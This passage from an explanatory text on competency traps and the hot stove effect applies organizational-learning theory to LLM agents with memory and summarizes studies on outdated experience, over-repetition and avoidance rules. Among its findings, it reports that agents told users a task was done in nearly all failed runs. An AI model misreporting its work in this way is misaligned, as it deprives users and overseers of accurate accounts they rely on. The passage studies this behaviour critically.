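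Economists draw a similar distinction. Langlois (2009) explains in *QWERTY in the Long Run* that Liebowitz and Margolis reserve their strongest category of path dependence for outcomes that are regrettable afterwards and that someone could have avoided beforehand. A workshop that learned of B's potential too late might regret its choice without having made an avoidable error. It could still have been in a competency trap, because the trap depends on what practice with B would have achieved, even if nobody could have known this beforehand.

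A competency trap differs from plain inertia because a trapped organization may be quite willing to change as soon as another procedure gives better results. If B would find 75% of faults on its first use and the workshop still refused to try it, lack of practice would not be the obstacle. The workshop might refuse out of habit, or because the manager who introduced A was protecting her reputation. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) notes that the Encyclopaedia Britannica used the keyboard story as evidence of human inertia, but David explicitly rejected custom as the explanation.

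A workshop can also fall into a competency trap when conditions change, even if it originally chose the best procedure available. Suppose A finds 95% of faults in old machines but only 70% in new ones, while B can reach 90% in the new ones with practice. Once the new machines arrive, the workshop is trapped if B's poor early results keep it from practising B. It is more likely to escape than a workshop that has always found 70% of faults, because the sudden fall from 95% may take it below its target and prompt it to search for a better procedure.

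According to Galbraith and Kay, QWERTY went through a similar change when typewriter designs improved and its advantage in preventing jams mattered less. Whether QWERTY then became a competency trap depends on whether another layout would be better for people who had learned that layout, which is disputed.

### A trap without a false belief

Unlike superstitious learning, a competency trap doesn't require a false belief about causes. The workshop's staff may know how often each procedure works for them today, and even that B would reach 90% with practice, but they will still use A if their manager judges them on this week's results. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, likewise found that increasing returns can produce an inefficient outcome even when every choice is rational.

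The trap also differs from the hot stove effect, in which a bad early experience leads a learner to underestimate an option. In the workshop, the low estimate of B's present performance is accurate.

Better record-keeping therefore helps less with a competency trap than with superstition. The sales offices described earlier could learn from a large, careful comparison that their second sign-off was useless. In the workshop, more data on first attempts at B would only make staff more certain that it works half the time. They need results from people who have practised B, or a reason to expect improvement that is strong enough to justify the early losses.

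The two errors can still occur together. Staff who see that B currently works worse for them may conclude that it is a worse procedure. This false belief comes from their experience, so the competency trap has also produced superstitious learning. If the workshop then writes in its manual only that A is better, new staff will have no reason to practise B.

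## Agents that keep to a familiar procedure

People get better at a procedure because practice changes them, but practice cannot change a language model with fixed weights. In an agent, the texts and files that build up around the model could take the place of growing skill. An agent can save a script that worked, write notes about a tool's quirks, keep past episodes as worked examples, or refine the instructions it reads before each task.

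Suppose an agent extracts figures from company reports. It can search the text for keywords or write a program that reads the tables. Without any notes, keyword search works for 55% of reports and a program works for 60%. The agent happens to start with keyword search, and after twenty reports it has a list of the terms that companies use, which raises its success rate to 75%. The same amount of work on the other method would have produced a tested program that works for 90%. If the agent now compares 75% for keyword search with 60% for a program, it stays with keyword search and keeps adding to those notes, without ever writing any on programs.

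This would be a competency trap, and a study that claims to have found one has to show three things:

- The agent has access to a procedure that would work better after equal practice.
- Using the inferior procedure improves it, through something the agent stores.
- The agent stays with the inferior procedure because it gives better results at present.

An agent may also stick to A out of habit, which looks the same from outside as a competency trap. A researcher could distinguish the two by giving the agent a finished program for B. A trapped agent would switch, because B's 90% is higher than A's 75%, but an agent acting out of habit would keep searching for keywords. The researcher could also delete the notes on A, which would immediately make B the better choice, whereas a manager cannot delete an employee's skill.

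### Tools that change without notice

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on agents that repeat what once worked. The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar calls an event's participants "attendees" and the other calls them "guests". In the task list, priority 1 is the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

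An agent first completed a task on one version and then received a similar task on either the same version, where its experience was valid, or the other version, where its experience was out of date. Other agents did the later task with no experience. Xu and colleagues ran 12,624 episodes across six models and excluded 136 of them.

The agent received no notice of the change. The service returned the same acknowledgement for an outdated call as for a correct one, even if it had stored an event without participants. But the agent could search the current documentation before acting and read the stored entry afterwards.

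In one part of the experiment, the documentation was incomplete. For instance, it defined priority as a number from 1 to 4 but didn't specify whether 1 or 4 was the highest. The user had explained this in the earlier task. Agents with valid experience succeeded in 100% of tasks, agents without experience in 63%, and agents with out-of-date experience in 23%. All of the agents with out-of-date experience used the old meaning in their first attempt, so they succeeded only if they later corrected the entry.

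Agents with out-of-date experience did badly even when the documentation was complete. They succeeded in 26% to 49% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, compared with 88% to 100% for agents without experience. The 49% is for cases where the tool definition the agent saw already listed the new field or value. One agent noticed that the definition no longer included a field and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

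When only the documentation gave the fields, every agent without experience searched it before making a change, but at most 6% of agents with experience did, whether that experience was valid or out of date. The agents told the user that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation and in 405 of the 438 with incomplete documentation. An agent that wrote a lesson after such a run would probably record the outdated call as a success.

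Agents that read the stored entry after making the old call almost always caught the error. When the tool definition listed the new field or value, or the documentation explained a number's new meaning, 94 of the 97 runs that made the old call and then read the entry succeeded. Of the 184 runs that made the old call without reading the entry, 183 failed. Qwen3.8-Flash read the entry after every change and succeeded every time, while MiniMax-M3 never read it and succeeded in 5% of tasks.

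### Which remedies worked

Xu and colleagues tried several additions to the later task for agents with out-of-date experience. The table shows success rates, with the average number of model calls in brackets.

| Addition | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% (4.0) | 23% (4.8) |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% (3.9) | Not tested |
| Standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% (4.0) | Not tested |
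| Same instruction next to the request | 99% (3.7) | 25% (5.1) |
| Service returns the stored entry after each change | 79% (4.6) | Not tested |
| Instruction to read the stored entry and correct it | 91% (6.5) | 69% (10.6) |

The standing instruction did harm. Agents obeyed it 98% of the time in the earlier task but only 4% in the later one. They had therefore read the old version's documentation, which may have made them more confident in the old call. The same instruction solved the problem when it was placed next to the request, but only if the documentation contained the answer. Reading the stored entry helped in both settings, but it took more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience needed.

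The same tendency that made agents repeat an outdated call also made them repeat a useful check. In some runs, Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step in which the agent read the stored entry. After this example, 84% of agents read the entry in the later task and 88% succeeded, compared with 30% and 46% after a task they had done on their own.

### A habit, not a competency trap

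*Experience Rot* shows a habit that persists after a tool has changed, which is different from practice that keeps an agent from seeing a better alternative. The old call now works worse than the new one, so an agent that chose by actual results would drop it. The new call also needs no practice, since agents without experience mostly got it right when the documentation was complete.

Repetition made agents rely more on the old call. Among agents with out-of-date experience, 46% succeeded after one earlier task in the conversation, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. But agents with valid experience already succeeded almost every time after a single task, so the extra repetitions increased agents' reliance on the call without increasing their skill.

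The workshop in the previous section would at least have seen its results fall after its machines changed. Here the service's acknowledgement hid the fall, so even the most demanding target would not have prompted the agent to search for another method.

Relying on experience was also reasonable up to a point. When documentation is incomplete, an agent with out-of-date experience does 40 percentage points worse than one with no experience, while an agent with valid experience does 37 points better. Relying on experience therefore helps on average if the chance that the tool has changed is below about 48%. The agents' behaviour is harder to defend when the documentation was complete, because one search would have given them the answer.

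The benefit of experience was even larger when the later task needed information from the earlier one, such as who sits on "my review panel". Agents without the earlier task succeeded in 3% to 10% of these cases, while agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 47% to 76%, depending on whether they had the earlier conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. The change in the tool still lowered their success rate by 20 to 53 percentage points compared with agents whose experience was still valid, and the drop was largest when the whole conversation remained in the agent's context.

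The services were small and artificial. Each pair of versions differed in only one detail, whereas real changes often come in groups and some cause visible errors. Four of the six models are small or fast, so the results may not hold for the strongest agents. Xu and colleagues registered most of their predictions for complete documentation in advance, but they did not register the part with incomplete documentation.

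### When the agent can see its failures

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, tested agents that did receive error messages. Each agent had three groups of scheduling tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time, and which group worked changed without warning during a 90-turn session. At turn 40, Ye split each session into several versions. In one version, the same group kept working. In another, that group stopped working and one that had never worked before started.

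| Model | Turns completed, same tools | Turns completed, new tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 coped mainly by calling several groups in the same turn, which usually included the working one but required extra calls. The other three models often kept calling the same combination of groups, even when every one of those calls failed.

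Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure, the same rule that the impulsive workshop followed in the previous section. With this rule, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer missed the working group when it changed, but the other two models hardly improved. The tools differed only in whether they worked, so no agent could become more skilled with one group than with another. The experiment therefore shows persistence despite poor results, not a competency trap.

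Correct examples can also distract a model from a better method. *MemTrapBench* (2026) describes a model that has problems solved with basic arithmetic in its memory and then overlooks factorials in a problem that needs them. Models performed worse with every memory strategy in the benchmark than with no memory. The benchmark uses conversations designed to produce this effect, so the result is weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary use.

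In *When Not to Imitate*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that resemble past successes but require a different tool. Adding skills drawn from those successes increased the model's preference for the wrong tool by 47% compared with no memory. They suggest noting in each skill when it applies and what to avoid, and report that this improved success on one benchmark by up to 23.8% over memories built from successes alone. In both studies a better method was available, but neither tested whether practice had improved the familiar one.

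*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes an agent that adjusted the controls of a trapped-ion physics experiment, partly to make the ion keep its quantum state for longer. The agent handled the routine cycle of measuring and fitting by itself. But it kept refining methods that could bring no further improvement, such as tuning the same two controls, until the human operator redirected it.

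This looks like a competency trap, because the agent kept refining an approach after a better one was available. But when the researchers later posed the same sub-problems in a fresh session, the model solved every one. It apparently needed only a reason to think of the better approach, not practice with it. The researchers blame the accumulated conversation, which kept the problem framed in the old way, but caution that they observed only one campaign.

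### Memory that works like practice

Stored experience can improve an agent's performance over time, which is a necessary condition for a competency trap. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that answered questions about patient records by writing code, one that predicted a car's path, and one that identified attacks on a network. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini.

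All three showed what Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. When a new task closely resembled one in memory, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. This correlation is weak evidence of copying, since similar tasks often have similar answers. The effect of changing what goes into memory is more informative.

| What the agent added to its memory | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
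|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fixed set of examples) | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every run | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Runs that matched the right answer | 39% | 51% | 63% |

When the agents stored everything, they retrieved their own mistakes, repeated them and stored the results again. They improved when they stored only correct runs, and the driving agent kept getting better as its memory grew. This is reasonably similar to practice, but identifying the correct runs required an answer key, which a working agent would rarely have.

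Deleting examples that had led to bad results helped further if the judgement of those results was reliable. Deletion based on the correct answers raised accuracy on patient records from 39% to 43%. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 61% to 53%.

None of these agents had to choose between two procedures. An agent that keeps adding good examples of one method may become less likely to try another, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

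### Repeated strategies in unfamiliar games

It is easier to see in games whether agents try other methods. In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 text games with hidden rules, some deliberately odd. In one, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Agents and college students played each game several times and could use what they learned from earlier attempts.

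In games that stayed the same between attempts, the agents repeated themselves more than people did. On a scale where 1 means identical sequences of actions, consecutive attempts had an average similarity of 0.66 for agents and 0.54 for people. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. The people were the three highest scorers in each game, and choosing players by their best score favours those who recovered from a setback. The second comparison rests on 13 of 39 cases for people and 52 of 238 for agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the agents used Claude Opus 5, and some kept no memory between attempts. Those agents may repeat themselves because the same model faces the same opening situation, rather than because of experience.

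In one run of a game about combining gems, an agent using Claude Opus 5 failed with one combination, concluded that it should never combine gems of that level, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points when the best possible score was 791. This resembles the hot stove effect more than a competency trap, because the agent gave up the alternative over a false belief it formed after a failure.

Repeating a good strategy also has advantages. The best human player in each game peaked at an average of 84% of the reference score, slightly above the 82% of the best agent system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5. But the agent system had a higher average across all attempts, at 62% compared with 54% for the best players.

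Memory generally helped the agents. The table compares average scores across all attempts for agents with no memory, agents that kept full records, and agents that kept only workflows extracted from successful attempts.

| Model | No memory | Full records | Workflows from successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.6 | 48.2 | 37.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.9 | 48.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 30.5 | 37.3 | 28.9 |

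Of these, the workflows most resemble an organization's routines, and they helped least. They may have kept agents using procedures that worked only moderately well. But they also left out failures and much of the detail, and either omission could explain the result.

### Firms made of agents

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, studied the question in company strategy rather than single tasks. Language models played the managers, critics and board of a simulated firm, which had to choose its line of business at nine points between 1990 and 2040. After each decision, a judge described what happened next and added lessons to a "Playbook" that the firm consulted in later periods.

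Three of these four firms collected lessons about technology, markets or buyers, and changed their identity at all eight transitions. The fourth firm's lessons were all about how to test an idea before investing in it. It changed its identity at three transitions and kept the same cautious method for fifty simulated years without releasing a product.

Ghosh concludes that the content of memory shaped each firm's character. That is plausible, but the fourth firm also had a separate critic that set numerical conditions for every project, which alone could have stopped it from building anything. All the firms also had instructions to reinvent themselves unless they could justify staying the same, so the frequent changes in the other three may have had little to do with their lessons. The later firms had probably also seen records from the first.

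Another result looks more like a competency trap. In all 24 decisions that the judge compared with real history, it rated the firm higher for recognizing the coming change than for choosing a business. In 1996, for example, one firm's research memo proposed ranking web pages by the clicks they received, but the board chose a service for exchanging business documents, which was closer to what the firm already had. However, the models already had information about how history turned out, and the same model played the firm and judged it. The simulation also didn't measure whether a firm was getting better at its business. The judge guessed the firm's revenues, so nobody can say whether the familiar choice gave better results at the time.

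### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies meets all three conditions for a competency trap. Agents clearly repeat familiar procedures, and stored examples can make them better at a task. But no experiment has given an agent two procedures that both improve with use and then checked whether skill with the worse one kept it from learning the better one.

Tools for such an experiment already exist. *PATH-Bench* (2026) controls the order in which eight kinds of agent encounter their tasks and measures how this affects later performance. A researcher could do the same with the two ways of extracting figures from company reports. Half of the agents would start with A and half with B, and then all of them would choose freely. Other agents would practise each procedure until they stopped improving, to establish how well it can perform. About 100 runs with each procedure would usually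 be enough to tell 75% from 90%.

If the agents that began with A stayed with it, some of them should then receive the finished program for B. Any that switched would have been in a competency trap, since copying one file was enough to make them change. If others still used A, they would have the habit that Xu and colleagues found, and a better program would not be enough to change what they do.

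## Avoidance after early failure and the speed of learning

A learner can also end up with an inferior procedure because it gave up on a better one too soon. In the hot stove effect, a few bad results make a procedure look worse than it is, so the learner avoids it and never gets the new results that could correct the mistake.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the effect after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids all stove lids, even cold ones.

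### Why only one kind of mistake gets corrected

Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner that pursues what looks good and avoids what looks bad corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. For example, a purchasing manager who overrates a new supplier after trying it will order again, and late deliveries will lower her opinion. If she underrates the supplier, she will order elsewhere and get no new evidence that could raise her opinion.

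If a manager permanently drops any supplier after one late delivery, a supplier that delivers on time 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of surviving 20 orders (0.8 to the twentieth power). On average, it gets five orders.

That rule is harsh, but a careful manager has a similar problem. Suppose she knows that her old supplier delivers on time two-thirds of the time. She keeps an exact record of the new supplier's deliveries and stays with it as long as at least two-thirds have been on time. The new supplier is better, but she will still abandon it for good half the time, and in 36% of cases she will do so within two orders. If it were on time only 50% of the time, she would be certain to drop it eventually, after about three orders on average.

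This avoidance affects options with variable results most. Suppose the old supplier always takes ten days, while the new one averages ten days but is equally likely to be early or late by any given amount. The manager uses the new supplier until its average so far rises above ten days. The chance that she is still using it is 18% after 10 orders, 13% after 20 and 6% after 100. An observer would conclude that she dislikes risk, although she cares only about the average.

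Denrell and March simulated a learner that chooses repeatedly between a certain option and a risky one. The learner becomes more likely to repeat a choice when the result is above its target, and less likely when the result is below. It drifts towards the certain option even when the risky one is just as good on average. New options, which often start badly, are at a similar disadvantage. The simulations suggest that ordinary learning could produce the caution and resistance to change that people usually attribute to personality or culture.

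According to Denrell and March, the bias is weaker when a learner adapts slowly, adapts imprecisely or forgets, because the learner is then more likely to retry an option after a bad result. But such a learner also takes longer to drop options that really are bad. If the purchasing manager gives every new supplier ten orders before judging it, her chance of keeping the one that is on time 80% of the time rises from 50% to 77%. But with the supplier that is on time only half the time, she can expect at least 1.7 more late deliveries than with her old supplier, compared with about 0.5 under her original rule.

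Denrell later extended the argument to learners that use a disappointing option less often but don't drop it. If the manager cuts her orders from ten a month to one, she still gets some evidence, but so slowly that a mistakenly low opinion can last much longer than a mistakenly high one.

The effect depends on missing evidence. A bank that turns down a loan applicant never learns whether he would have repaid. The purchasing manager, however, could correct her opinion if a trade journal published every supplier's delivery record.

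### How much one result should count

How easily an early failure drives a learner away depends on how much it changes the learner's estimate. A common rule for updating an estimate is:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a learner estimates that a tool works 84% of the time and the tool then fails, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to about 76%. A learning rate of 1 lowers it to 0%, because the latest outcome completely replaces the earlier estimate.

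Switching tools after every failure amounts to learning at a rate of one, where the estimate for each tool is simply its last result. After a success, the estimate for the current tool is 1, so the learner stays. After a failure, both estimates are 0, because the other tool also failed the last time the learner used it. The learner breaks the tie by choosing the tool that hasn't just failed.

Suppose one tool works 84% of the time and the other 60%. The switching learner switches away from the better tool after 16% of its runs and from the worse one after 40%. In the long run it switches in each direction equally often, so it uses the better tool 71% of the time (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.16)). It succeeds in 77% of runs, compared with 84% for always using the better tool and 72% for tossing a coin.

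This learner ignores most of the information it could learn from, but it avoids the hot stove effect because it returns to the better tool whenever the worse one fails. A learner that permanently abandons the better tool succeeds only 60% of the time.

The table shows how slower learning protects against bad luck. The learner starts with correct estimates of 84% for the better tool and 60% for the other, and it switches when its estimate for the better tool falls below 60%.

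| Learning rate | Failures in a row before switching | Chance of that many failures by bad luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | 7 | Under 0.001% |

If the better tool has really broken, the middle column also shows how many jobs fail before the learner reacts. A learner that uses a plain average over a long record reacts even more slowly, needing 95 failures in a row with the sample log described earlier.

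Fast learning is therefore right when a breakdown is likely enough. Suppose a broken tool always fails and stays broken, while the other tool is unaffected. Switching after one failure makes sense if, before the failure, there was at least a 6% chance that the tool had broken. After two failures in a row, a prior chance of 1% is enough, and after three, about 0.2%. An agent working with a service that often goes down should switch after the first failure, but where breakdowns are rare it should wait for a second or third. It could also check the tool's status, which may show whether the tool is broken without wasting a job.

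Simulations of organizations led to similar conclusions. Herriott, Levinthal and March's *Learning from Experience in Organizations* (1985) modelled organizations that divide their effort between activities while improving at them and adjusting their targets. Fast learners could commit to an activity that looked good early and become so skilled at it that a better one no longer appealed. Slow learners spread their effort for longer, which lowers their performance when the activity that looked best early really is the best.

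Lounamaa and March (1987), in *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team*, studied what happens when several parts of an organization learn at once. Each part's changes affect the results the others learn from, so frequent adjustment can make it hard for any of them to tell what its own changes did. Suppose the production department makes a change that raises output by 3 units, and in the same month the sales department makes a change that lowers it by 5. Output falls by 2, so both departments undo their changes. The production department has given up a good idea because of the sales department's mistake, and it may never try the idea again. If the departments had taken turns, each would have seen the effect of its own change.

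### How language models respond to the last result

Experiments on repeated choice give some idea of how fast language models learn from results in their prompts. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on four tasks of 100 rounds each and compared them with 110 people. In one task, a safe option always gave 0 points, while a risky option added 1 point 90% of the time and subtracted 10 points otherwise.

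The models relied heavily on the latest round. They chose the option with the higher payoff in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and how the prompt presented the history, compared with 67% for people. After a 10-point loss they mostly avoided the risky option in the next round, but this avoidance had almost disappeared one round later. This pattern is close to a learning rate of one. The models mostly followed the latest result even when the prompt listed every earlier payoff, which would have let them compare averages.

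The avoidance was probably so brief because the models were also shown what the unchosen option would have earned. After a model switched away from the risky option, the next round usually showed that the option would have earned a point. The experiment therefore cannot test for the hot stove effect, which depends on avoidance preventing the learner from seeing such results.

In another of Horowitz and Plonsky's tasks, a risky option loses 1 point 90% of the time and wins 10 points otherwise, so on average it is slightly better than a safe option that always gives 0. A learner that remembered only the last result from each option would have a 90% chance of abandoning the risky option after trying it once, and would then never discover that it was better.

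In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play 100-round games in which the models saw only the results of the options they chose. Each combination of settings was tested in 200 games. When one option succeeded 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models switched after 1% to 10% of failures under the least random settings. When both options succeeded only 25% of the time, the models still chose the same option in at least 80% of rounds in most games.

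Wang, Ward and Zhang fitted the update rule above to these choices and estimated typical learning rates between 0.09 and 0.33, which imply much slower learning than switching after every failure. However, the fitted rule did not account for a tendency to repeat the last answer, which would also make a model appear to learn slowly.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they gave the models different feedback. Horowitz and Plonsky showed their models when the other option would have paid more, which is a reason to switch, while Wang, Ward and Zhang showed theirs only that their own choice had failed. The models and payoffs also differed, so neither experiment establishes a single learning speed for language models.

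DeepSeek may have shown lasting avoidance in a few of the games with unequal options. Under the least random settings, it chose the better option in 95% of rounds. The variation between games is about what we would expect if it chose the worse option in nearly every round of one game in twenty and the better option in nearly every round of the others. The models almost always tried the better option first, so an early failure may have driven DeepSeek away from it in those few games. But this is a guess from averages, and such errors are less likely in a test where the models' usual first choice is also the best one.

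Learning speed only partly explains how often a learner tries something again. *Cautious Exploitation*, a paper on search in organizations, distinguishes how an organization updates its beliefs from how strictly it acts on them. The distinction applies to models too. In *S1CogBench* (2026), a model called Minitaur chose the same option in all 800 rounds of a task in which the best option changed. The probability it gave that option varied from 56% to 93%, but its choice stayed the same because the probability never fell below half.

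Other models in that test did adapt. The model Intern chose the new best option in 42% of the first five rounds after a change and in 91% of rounds 15 to 19. Four others still chose it only 43% to 55% of the time in those later rounds.

Agents that use tools can also learn too slowly, as did some of the scheduling agents that Ye tested. When the group of tools that worked changed, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often settled on the right group if it had worked before, but on wrong ones if it had not. This resembles the hot stove effect, because the agent neglected tools with no record of success just when they had become useful. A preference for familiar tools could equally explain it.

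Models that reason before choosing might do better. In both experiments that estimated or compared learning patterns, the models had to answer with a single letter. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* reports that reasoning models show the most promise at exploitation, or choosing the best option given the results so far. Better exploitation may reduce overreaction to the last result, but it doesn't provide evidence about options the model has stopped trying.

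### Avoidance rules in an agent's memory

An agent that writes lessons can store avoidance directly in a rule. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) present an agent that keeps full records of past episodes and chooses one of four ways to use them before each task. It can read the records as they are, extract patterns of action from successes, draw up a plan from successes, or write rules, mainly from failures, about what to avoid.

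In an example they constructed, the agent fails to heat a tomato it isn't holding and, in another task, runs out of steps while searching cabinets and drawers for a microwave. It then writes that it should not heat an object without holding it and should not search the cabinets for the microwave. The first rule always holds in this environment, but the second holds only when the microwave is in plain view. If the agent stored the second rule and later shortened it to "do not search cabinets", it would miss every object inside a cabinet and gather no evidence against the rule.

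Their agent avoids this problem by discarding its guidance after each task. When Wang, Panaganti and Zhou stored the guidance for later tasks instead, success fell in all four comparisons.

| Model and tasks | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household tasks | 55% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout, online shopping | 46% | 34% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96% | 93% |
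| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54% | 47% |

These figures combine all the kinds of guidance, so the harm may have come from bad advice about what to do as much as from avoidance rules. The comparison also doesn't show whether agents avoided anything that would have worked. When Qwen3-Coder-Next was limited to one kind of guidance, plans worked best on the household tasks and action patterns worked best on the shopping tasks, so avoidance rules were not the best choice on either.

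Deleting a bad rule may not undo its effects. The agent's records still contain what it did while following the rule, and it may infer the same rule from them again. An avoidance rule is harder to undo because the records from that period contain no attempts at the avoided option, so even after deleting the rule, the agent has no recent evidence that the option works.

The system does guard against the hot stove effect when it chooses between the four uses of memory. It scores each use by averaging its past results on similar tasks and adding a bonus, which is larger for uses it has tried less often. In the constructed example, reading the records directly and extracting action patterns both average 0.10, but reading the records scores 0.64 and extracting patterns 0.48, because the first has been tried twice and the second four times. The system also tries each use several times at the start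 and makes about one choice in ten at random.

An early failure therefore lowers the average but doesn't rule out another attempt. This safeguard applies only to the choice of how to use memory, so an agent could still read an avoidance rule and stop trying a good tool within the task.

### Task order and early mistakes

If early failures do lasting harm, the order of an agent's tasks should matter. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* with ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores only procedures from successful runs. Both systems used GPT-5-mini and received the true result of each task, so mistaken self-grading was not a major problem.

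On WebArena, a set of 812 web tasks, an agent without memory completed 54.8% of the tasks. With ReasoningBank and the usual task order, the success rate was 56.3%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. In two shuffled orders, ReasoningBank lowered the success rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

The usual order begins with easy tasks. The agent without memory succeeded in about 75% of the first ones, but in fewer than 40% after task 150. Shuffling brings difficult tasks forward, so an agent fails more often while its memory is nearly empty. This fits the hot stove effect, but avoidance rules can't be the whole explanation, because Agent Workflow Memory, which writes no lessons from failures, did just as badly. In one shuffled order it achieved 49.1%, compared with 49.8% for ReasoningBank.

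Memory also seemed to make results less repeatable. Ye and colleagues ran each system three times in the usual order and found that the spread between runs was larger with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, and more than 50% larger in 11. On tasks involving the software site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst run was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank.

Early luck could cause this by filling each run's memory with different lessons. But three runs give a very rough measure of spread. Even if memory made no difference, about seven of the 24 comparisons would be expected to show an increase of more than 50%. The comparisons also share baselines, so they are not independent.

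One example comes close to the hot stove effect. A map website sometimes failed to load, so the agent estimated distances with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. Some of these estimates happened to be accepted as correct. The agent stored the method in memory and used it more and more, especially in runs where it had stored the method early.

If the agent stopped trying the map because of a few loading failures, it could not discover that the site was working again. But Ye and colleagues counted how often the agent retrieved lessons about the formula, not how often it skipped a working map. The formula's occasional successes could explain why it spread, even if the agent never avoided the map for long.

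Ye and colleagues told the model that writes the lessons which actions had failed, how the evaluator had scored the task and which methods the environment did not support. This extra information raised the success rate by 2.9 percentage points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other, but the agent still did worse than with no memory.

### How long avoidance would last

In Nakayashiki's experiment, lessons from failures had the stronger effect. This shows that a failure can lead an agent to avoid a good option once. The long-term harm depends on what the agent does after that choice.

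Suppose again that the tools work 84% and 60% of the time, and that each failure of the better tool has an 11.6% chance (the average rate in the experiment) of producing a lesson that turns the agent away from it. If each such lesson affects only the next run, the agent uses the worse tool in about 2% of runs, which adds roughly 0.4 failures per hundred runs. If the lesson instead makes the agent abandon the better tool permanently, half of such agents will abandon it within 37 runs, and each will then fail 24 more times per hundred runs on average. The experiment measured the effect on one choice, and that result is compatible with either outcome.

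A longer experiment could distinguish a temporary overreaction from the hot stove effect. Some agents would get an unlucky first result with the better tool and others a lucky one, and both groups would then work through several hundred jobs with their memories intact. If the difference between the groups soon disappeared, the first failure would have caused only a temporary overreaction. If the difference lasted, but disappeared in a version where agents also saw how the unused tool would have performed, that would be good evidence of the hot stove effect.

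The result would probably depend on the memory's design. An agent like Reflexion, which keeps only a few recent reflections, would soon lose an old avoidance rule. ReasoningBank never deletes its lessons, but the worse tool's frequent failures could produce new lessons that lead the agent back to the better tool. A log of both tools' past results would help too. However, an agent that stops using a tool stops adding to that tool's record, and may eventually dismiss the old results as out of date.

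## Lessons kept without the history behind them

An avoidance rule does more harm when nobody can tell how little evidence supports it. A lesson can be stored without a record of how many cases it came from, the conditions in which they occurred or any doubts about what they meant, just as a routine can be passed to new staff without its history.

Suppose an agent reads in its memory that a file converter fails on large files, and then converts five large files successfully. If the lesson came from one failure in one attempt, these successes should largely overturn it, but not if it came from 30 failures in 30 attempts. A common way to estimate a success rate from few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Counting the five successes, this gives 75% if there was one earlier failure and 16% if there were 30. An agent cannot tell which estimate applies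 if its memory doesn't include the number of earlier attempts.

### One failure and three rewrites

This invented lesson goes through three rounds of consolidation.

| Version | Text | What the rewrite removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The converter failed once on a large file while the server was busy. File size may be the cause. | |
| First rewrite | The converter fails on large files. | The number of cases, the busy server and the doubt about the cause |
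| Second rewrite | The converter is unreliable. | The condition that the file is large |
| Third rewrite | Never use the converter. | The reason, and with it any room for exceptions |

Each version is a passable summary of the one before it, but a model given only the previous version cannot detect what earlier summaries left out.

Suppose the original guess was right and the converter always fails on large files, which make up 2% of the total. It works on 95% of the others, while another tool works on 85% of all files. An agent that always uses the converter succeeds on about 93% of files. Switching tools only for large files raises this to about 95%, but never using the converter lowers it to 85%. The lesson was slightly useful when it applied only to large files, but it is worse than no lesson once it rules out the converter entirely. An agent that obeys this broader version never tries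 the converter, so it collects no results that could correct the lesson.

*CaliMem* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent drew too broad a conclusion from one result. The agent was testing ways of preparing data, and its score fell after it rebalanced the data by changing the mix of categories. It recorded the fall accurately but concluded that rebalancing was generally ineffective. It did not try rebalancing again, although other settings might have worked. The proposed remedy starts by storing results separately from the agent's conclusions about them.

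### What repeated rewriting does to a useful memory

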